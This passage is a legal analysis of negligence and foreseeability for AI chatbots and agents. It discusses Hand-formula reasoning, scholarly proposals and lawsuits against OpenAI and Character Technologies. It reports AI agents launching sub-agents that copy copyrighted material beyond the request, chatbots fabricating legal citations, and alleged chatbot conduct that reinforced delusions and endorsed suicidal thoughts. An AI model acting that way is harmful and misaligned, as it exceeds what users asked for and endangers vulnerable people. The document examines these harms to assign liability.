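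Erdélyi and Erdélyi would make negligence harder to prove in another way, even when harm is foreseeable. To the Hand formula, which weighs expected harm against the burden of preventing it, they would add the technology's benefit to society, $U$:

$$P \times L > B + U$$

Suppose a safety test costs \$2 million and would prevent an expected \$5 million of harm. Under the original formula, skipping it is negligent. If a court adds \$4 million to the cost of the test for the chatbot's social benefits, the total rises to \$6 million and skipping the test is no longer negligent. But the benefits belong in this comparison only if running the test would sacrifice them. If the company can run the test and release the chatbot a month later, society loses at most a month of benefits.

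### What unpredictable agents imply

AI agents make the wide excuse more tempting, because their developers control less of what happens. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares them with human agents, such as employees. Under the American legal principles Kolt describes, an employer can be liable for negligently selecting, training or supervising an agent, but only for foreseeable harm. He thinks it is unclear whether this limit is appropriate for AI agents, whose behaviour is highly unpredictable and hard for outsiders to monitor.

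He accepts that agents are unpredictable but questions whether liability should stop at foreseeable harm, so his argument does not support a wider excuse for the people who build and use them. He would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. A developer that had seen the results of safety tests and could have changed the agent's design would bear more liability than a user who had no access to the results or the design.

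Kolt also quotes another scholar, Oliver, who warns that if agency law makes people liable only for agents they control, the operators of AI programs could avoid liability by failing to control them. The wide excuse has the same defect, because it would best protect developers who tested least and sold their products for the most purposes.

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) agree that autonomy can shield developers and users, because it "obscures the foreseeability and intent" on which legal doctrines depend. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user didn't ask for the copying, and the developer never knew about the request.

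One proposal is that courts examine how the system works, including what goals it pursued, how it predicted the results of its actions, and what safeguards it had. Safeguards are probably the easiest to check. A court can find out whether the agent needed a person's approval to launch other agents, or whether the developer had limited what those agents could download. The developer could easily have foreseen that an agent told to gather information might take material it had no right to copy, even though it couldn't have known which websites the agents would copy.

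### Judging the decision to release

Rane argues that a model's unpredictability is itself predictable. AI behaviour, in her phrase, is "foreseeably unforeseeable". The argument is roughly this:

1. Developers know that their models will sometimes behave in harmful ways that nobody can predict in detail.
2. Ordinary users don't know how a model is likely to fail, and can't easily find out.
3. A company that knowingly releases such a product is responsible for deciding whether the release is reasonable and what precautions to take.
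4. Therefore the fact that nobody predicted a particular failure does not excuse the company.

The paradox in her title is that the people best able to discover harmful behaviour have little incentive to look for it. A company that tests its model and finds a problem has to fix the problem or explain why it didn't, but a company that doesn't test can say it didn't know about the problem.

Rane would change these incentives with legal presumptions, which a court accepts unless someone provides evidence against them. Courts would presume that AI behaviour is very different from human behaviour and less predictable, and that nobody should use AI where its decisions carry a significant risk of harm. Regulators would assume that people will mistakenly attribute human qualities to AI systems, and that developers need incentives to test for dangers and publish what they find.

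A developer could rebut the presumptions on four grounds. Each is difficult for a general-purpose chatbot.

| What the developer could offer | Difficulty for a general-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|
| Published analyses of the full scope of the model's behaviour | No set of tests can cover every prompt |
| Independent tests on a representative sample of all its actual uses | The sample will miss rare uses, and a new product has no users to sample |
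| Data and code that outsiders can check | The tests may contain private conversations or trade secrets |
| A review before anyone uses the model for a new purpose | Users invent new purposes without telling the developer |

Rane's proposal to let trusted outsiders inspect confidential material securely reduces the third difficulty. The second difficulty is more serious. It resembles the problem of defining a training distribution but is easier to solve, because a company that hosts a chatbot can sample last month's prompts. At one point Rane also suggests tests on "a full range of possible inputs", which no company could carry out for open-ended text. Courts would have to settle for a good sample and targeted tests of known dangers.

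The presumption against using AI where it could cause harm also fits chatbots badly. It makes sense for a program that decides who gets medical treatment, but a user can ask a chatbot about recipes and then chest pains in the same conversation. The presumption would have to either apply to the whole product or come with a list of dangerous uses.

Rane also says, too strongly, that the developers of the main closed models publish no tests or analyses of how their models could go wrong. OpenAI has published comparisons between predicted and actual rates of bad behaviour, and Anthropic has disclosed that its models broke into real companies' systems, though outsiders still depend on what the companies choose to reveal.

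### How general a warning counts

The weakness of Rane's argument is that "something may go wrong" is true of nearly every product. A drug company knows that a new medicine may have unexpected side effects, but we don't usually conclude that it foresaw all of them. If such a general warning were enough, every harm would be foreseeable, and the argument would lead to the same conclusion as the claim that nothing lies outside a general-purpose system.

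One of Rane's own examples suggests a better level of description. A self-driving Uber car whose system did not recognise jaywalking killed a pedestrian crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Rane imagines that the car might have failed to learn about jaywalkers at all, or that its training data might have contained no red-headed ones. In the second case, the company could argue that a red-headed jaywalker was outside the car's training distribution. But anyone who puts a car on public roads can expect people to cross in the wrong place, whatever their hair colour. A description of the accident has to be specific enough to suggest a test or precaution, but it needn't include every detail.

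The Hand formula can then apply to the release as a whole. Suppose people ask a chatbot 100,000 questions a day about medicines, and one answer in 5,000 is dangerous, which makes 20 dangerous answers a day. If one in 100 of these leads to an injury costing \$50,000, the expected harm is \$10,000 a day. A safeguard that prevents half of that harm saves \$5,000 a day. If the safeguard costs \$4,000 a day, leaving it out is negligent, even though nobody could have predicted which answers would be dangerous.

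On this version of Rane's argument, a reasonable release can still lead to an injury. The developer is at fault only if it should have tested more, added a safeguard, warned users, or kept the product off the market.

### Fabricated citations

Invented legal citations show how a kind of failure becomes foreseeable. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for an injured airline passenger filed a brief citing six court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) describes similar incidents in Australia, Canada and several American courts, and argues that such fabrication is a "foreseeable engineering risk" rather than a random glitch.

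They base this on a very simplified model of how a language model chooses its next words. It has four types of content, each represented by a vector: facts $(0.4, -0.3)$, correct law $(0.8, 0)$, an unsettled legal question $(-0.2, -0.2)$ and fabrication $(0.9, 0.5)$. At each step, the program forms a weighted average $N$ of everything in the conversation so far, giving more weight to items similar to the latest one. It then produces the type of content $S$ with the largest value of

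$$S \cdot N$$

Given a prompt with two facts and two parts of an unsettled question, the model repeats facts twice, produces six passages of correct law, and then fabricates. Restrepo and colleagues warn that a lawyer who had checked the first few passages might have stopped checking before reaching the fabrication.

The researchers' own results don't support their claim that the unsettled question is the main cause of the fabrication. When the prompt contains only the two facts, the same calculation produces two passages of correct law and then a fabrication, so removing the question makes the failure come sooner. The result depends on the vectors the researchers chose, and a model with one such mechanism is weak evidence about commercial chatbots, which have many.

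The reported incidents are much better evidence that fabricated citations are foreseeable. Since 2024, the American Bar Association and several state bars have told lawyers to learn the limitations of these tools before using them for clients. Restrepo and colleagues draw conclusions mainly about lawyers, who remain responsible for what they file, and note that courts have no settled product-liability doctrine for such failures. But the incidents were public, so developers also know that their models invent cases. A developer could not now call another invented case unforeseeable just because the model had never seen the lawyer's exact question.

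### Who should prove that an input was unfamiliar?

A developer might still argue that an unfamiliar input caused a failure, but someone then has to prove that the input was unfamiliar. Kolt notes that outsiders cannot access the training data of the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. If the woman on warfarin had to prove that the training data covered her question, she would probably lose even if it did.

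It would be fairer to make the developer prove its own claim. Contract law has a similar rule. Under the United Nations convention on international sales, as Erdélyi and Erdélyi describe it, a party that breaks a contract can escape liability if it proves that something unforeseeable, unavoidable and beyond its control prevented it from performing.

Rane draws on *res ipsa loquitur*, a rule under which a court can infer negligence from an accident if the defendant controlled whatever caused it. The defendant then has to rebut the inference. The rule fits a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers better than a model that a customer has downloaded and retrained.

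A well-tested expert search of the data could be enough for the developer to prove that something does not appear in trillions of tokens, because civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. If the developer has not kept the records needed for a search, it should not benefit from their absence.

A business that builds on another company's model is in a harder position, because it has no access to the training data either. The electricity supplier could ask the model's developer for help, and could require it in their contract. Without that help, the supplier would have to defend itself with the evidence it has, such as its own tests and the messages it received.

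To defend itself, the developer would need to show that the input was unfamiliar, that the unfamiliarity caused the failure, and that reasonable testing would not have exposed it. The injured woman could contest the last point without seeing any training data, by asking the chatbot similar questions and recording its mistakes. She would need the version that answered her, which the company may have replaced. Courts could therefore require a company to keep old versions once it knows of a serious complaint.

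### A smaller excuse for a declared scope

A company that has done its work properly should have some protection, or it would have less reason to do it. The argument for a smaller excuse has these premises:

1. Before the failure, the company stated what the system was for, and its advertising was consistent with the statement.
2. It tested the system on a fair sample of that use and for dangers that experts could name.
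3. It took reasonable steps to keep the system within that use.
4. The harm came from a use that got past those steps, or from a kind of failure that reasonable testing would not have revealed.
5. Therefore the company is not at fault.

Suppose a customer of the electricity supplier disguises a question about rewiring a meter as a question about a bill, and gets dangerous advice. The supplier has a fair excuse if it had tested its filter against disguised requests and the filter had blocked nearly all of them. It has no excuse if the assistant ignores a customer who mentions an oxygen machine, because under the supplier's own scope statement, messages about illness go to staff.

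The excuse doesn't cover ordinary mistakes within the scope either. If the assistant misstates one bill in 2,000, the supplier can't call the next mistake unforeseeable, because it measured that rate in testing. The supplier has to argue instead that the rate was low enough and that it corrects mistakes quickly.

None of the conditions in this argument involves training data, so the supplier could meet them all without knowing what the underlying model was trained on. A search of the training data might help explain a failure, but the declared scope determines whether the company had accepted the use.

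Rane comes close to this position when she proposes a review before anyone uses a tested model for something new. She also says developers who test and disclose should have more protection from lawsuits. Her proposal would still need a rule for general-purpose products, whose makers have not limited the original use.

Specialised products could face a disadvantage, however. Kolt considers a rule, based on the law of human agents, that would hold a specialised AI agent to a higher standard than a general-purpose one doing the same job. He worries that companies such as OpenAI and Google would then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to firms with fewer resources. Narrowing the unforeseeability excuse would partly offset this, because a specialist that tested properly could use defences unavailable to the seller of an unlimited product.

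A developer can't turn a general chatbot into a specialised one just by publishing a notice. If the developer states in the notice that it has not tested the chatbot on drug doses, but the chatbot answers thousands of questions about them every day, the developer has not kept to the scope it declared. It could make the chatbot refuse such questions or send people to a pharmacist, or it could test the answers and extend the scope.

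### Unforeseeable use and unforeseeable behaviour

Companies can call either a user's behavior or a model's behavior "unforeseeable." The excuse about training distributions concerns the model's behavior. The woman on warfarin used the chatbot in an ordinary way, and the developer claims that nobody could have expected its answer.

A developer who pleads unforeseeable use is making a claim about the user. Suppose a man asks a chatbot when a shop closes, gets the right answer and uses it to plan a robbery. The chatbot behaved as its developer intended, and the developer had no way of knowing the man's plan, whether or not his question resembled the training data.

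OpenAI made this kind of excuse in a lawsuit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, a woman alleges in the suit that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, saying that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. The excuse is weaker if he described his plans to ChatGPT than if he asked only innocent-looking questions.

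In some cases, a user does something unusual and the model also responds in an unexpected way. Each needs separate evidence. Usage records can show whether the company should have expected the use, while tests and earlier complaints can show whether it should have expected the response.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. In August his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his death. Their allegations include failures to disengage, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which is written from the point of view of companies' defence lawyers. These allegations do not establish what caused his death.

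In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI pleaded "unforeseeable use" among its defences. Defendants often list every defence they may later need, so the phrase alone doesn't show how much OpenAI will rely on it. The defence is a claim about how the teenager used the product, not a claim that his messages were outside the model's training distribution.

The excuse looks weak if it means OpenAI could not have expected someone in distress to confide in ChatGPT. OpenAI builds safeguards for people in distress, so it has foreseen that some of its users will be in distress. In August 2025, it said publicly that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. OpenAI could make a narrower claim, such as that the user got around the safeguards in a way nobody could have expected. A court would need the conversations and the company's records to assess that.

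The August statement is more directly about the model's behaviour. It describes safeguards that become less reliable as a conversation grows, a kind of failure the company could test for without knowing what any particular user would say. But OpenAI made the statement after the death, so the parents would still have to show that the company knew of the weakness by April or would have found it with reasonable testing. Dated internal test results could settle much of this.

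In February 2026, the court ordered 12 cases against OpenAI to be coordinated. Raine was one of them as of June, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The request for coordination described eight cases, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' allegations across the coordinated cases, which are that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, that OpenAI designed it to please users, and that the company released it without adequate safety testing.

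If these allegations are true, it is harder to believe that nobody could have expected the way one teenager used ChatGPT. But similar incidents don't help prove that OpenAI should have foreseen his death unless it knew, or should have known, about them before he died.

### What courts have decided about chatbots

The early rulings dealt largely with questions that come before foreseeability. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had used the company's chatbots. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed design-defect and failure-to-warn claims to proceed, but the case settled before the court ruled on their merits.

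Lawyers disagree about whether the court found the chatbot to be a product. National Law Review reports that it did, while Mondaq says that the question remained open. *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, published by Moody's, offers a likely explanation. The court rejected the companies' argument that the chatbot was a service, because the claims concerned particular design features, such as the lack of age checks. It could allow those claims without deciding that everything the chatbot wrote was a product.

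A similar dispute could affect how much foreseeability matters in the San Francisco cases. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", and according to National Law Review, this would decide the cases if the court agreed. That may be too strong, since some plaintiffs also claim negligence. But a plaintiff left with only a negligence claim would have to prove carelessness, so what OpenAI could have foreseen would matter more.

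In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit filed on behalf of the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, OpenAI had argued that the suit duplicated a state case on behalf of his mother's estate. The judge disagreed because whether the chatbot encouraged delusions in a way that caused her death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his. The decision was about overlapping lawsuits, but the distinction would also matter for foreseeability. A developer might have good reason to expect a chatbot to endanger a vulnerable user without having the same reason to expect violence against someone else.

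When a court refuses to dismiss a case at this stage, it generally assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. It does not weigh test results, complaints and conversation records, the evidence most likely to show whether a use or response was foreseeable.

On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law, which represents families suing AI companies, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The date of each conversation could matter a great deal, because OpenAI could hardly say that after August 2025 it had no reason to expect its safeguards to weaken as a conversation went on.
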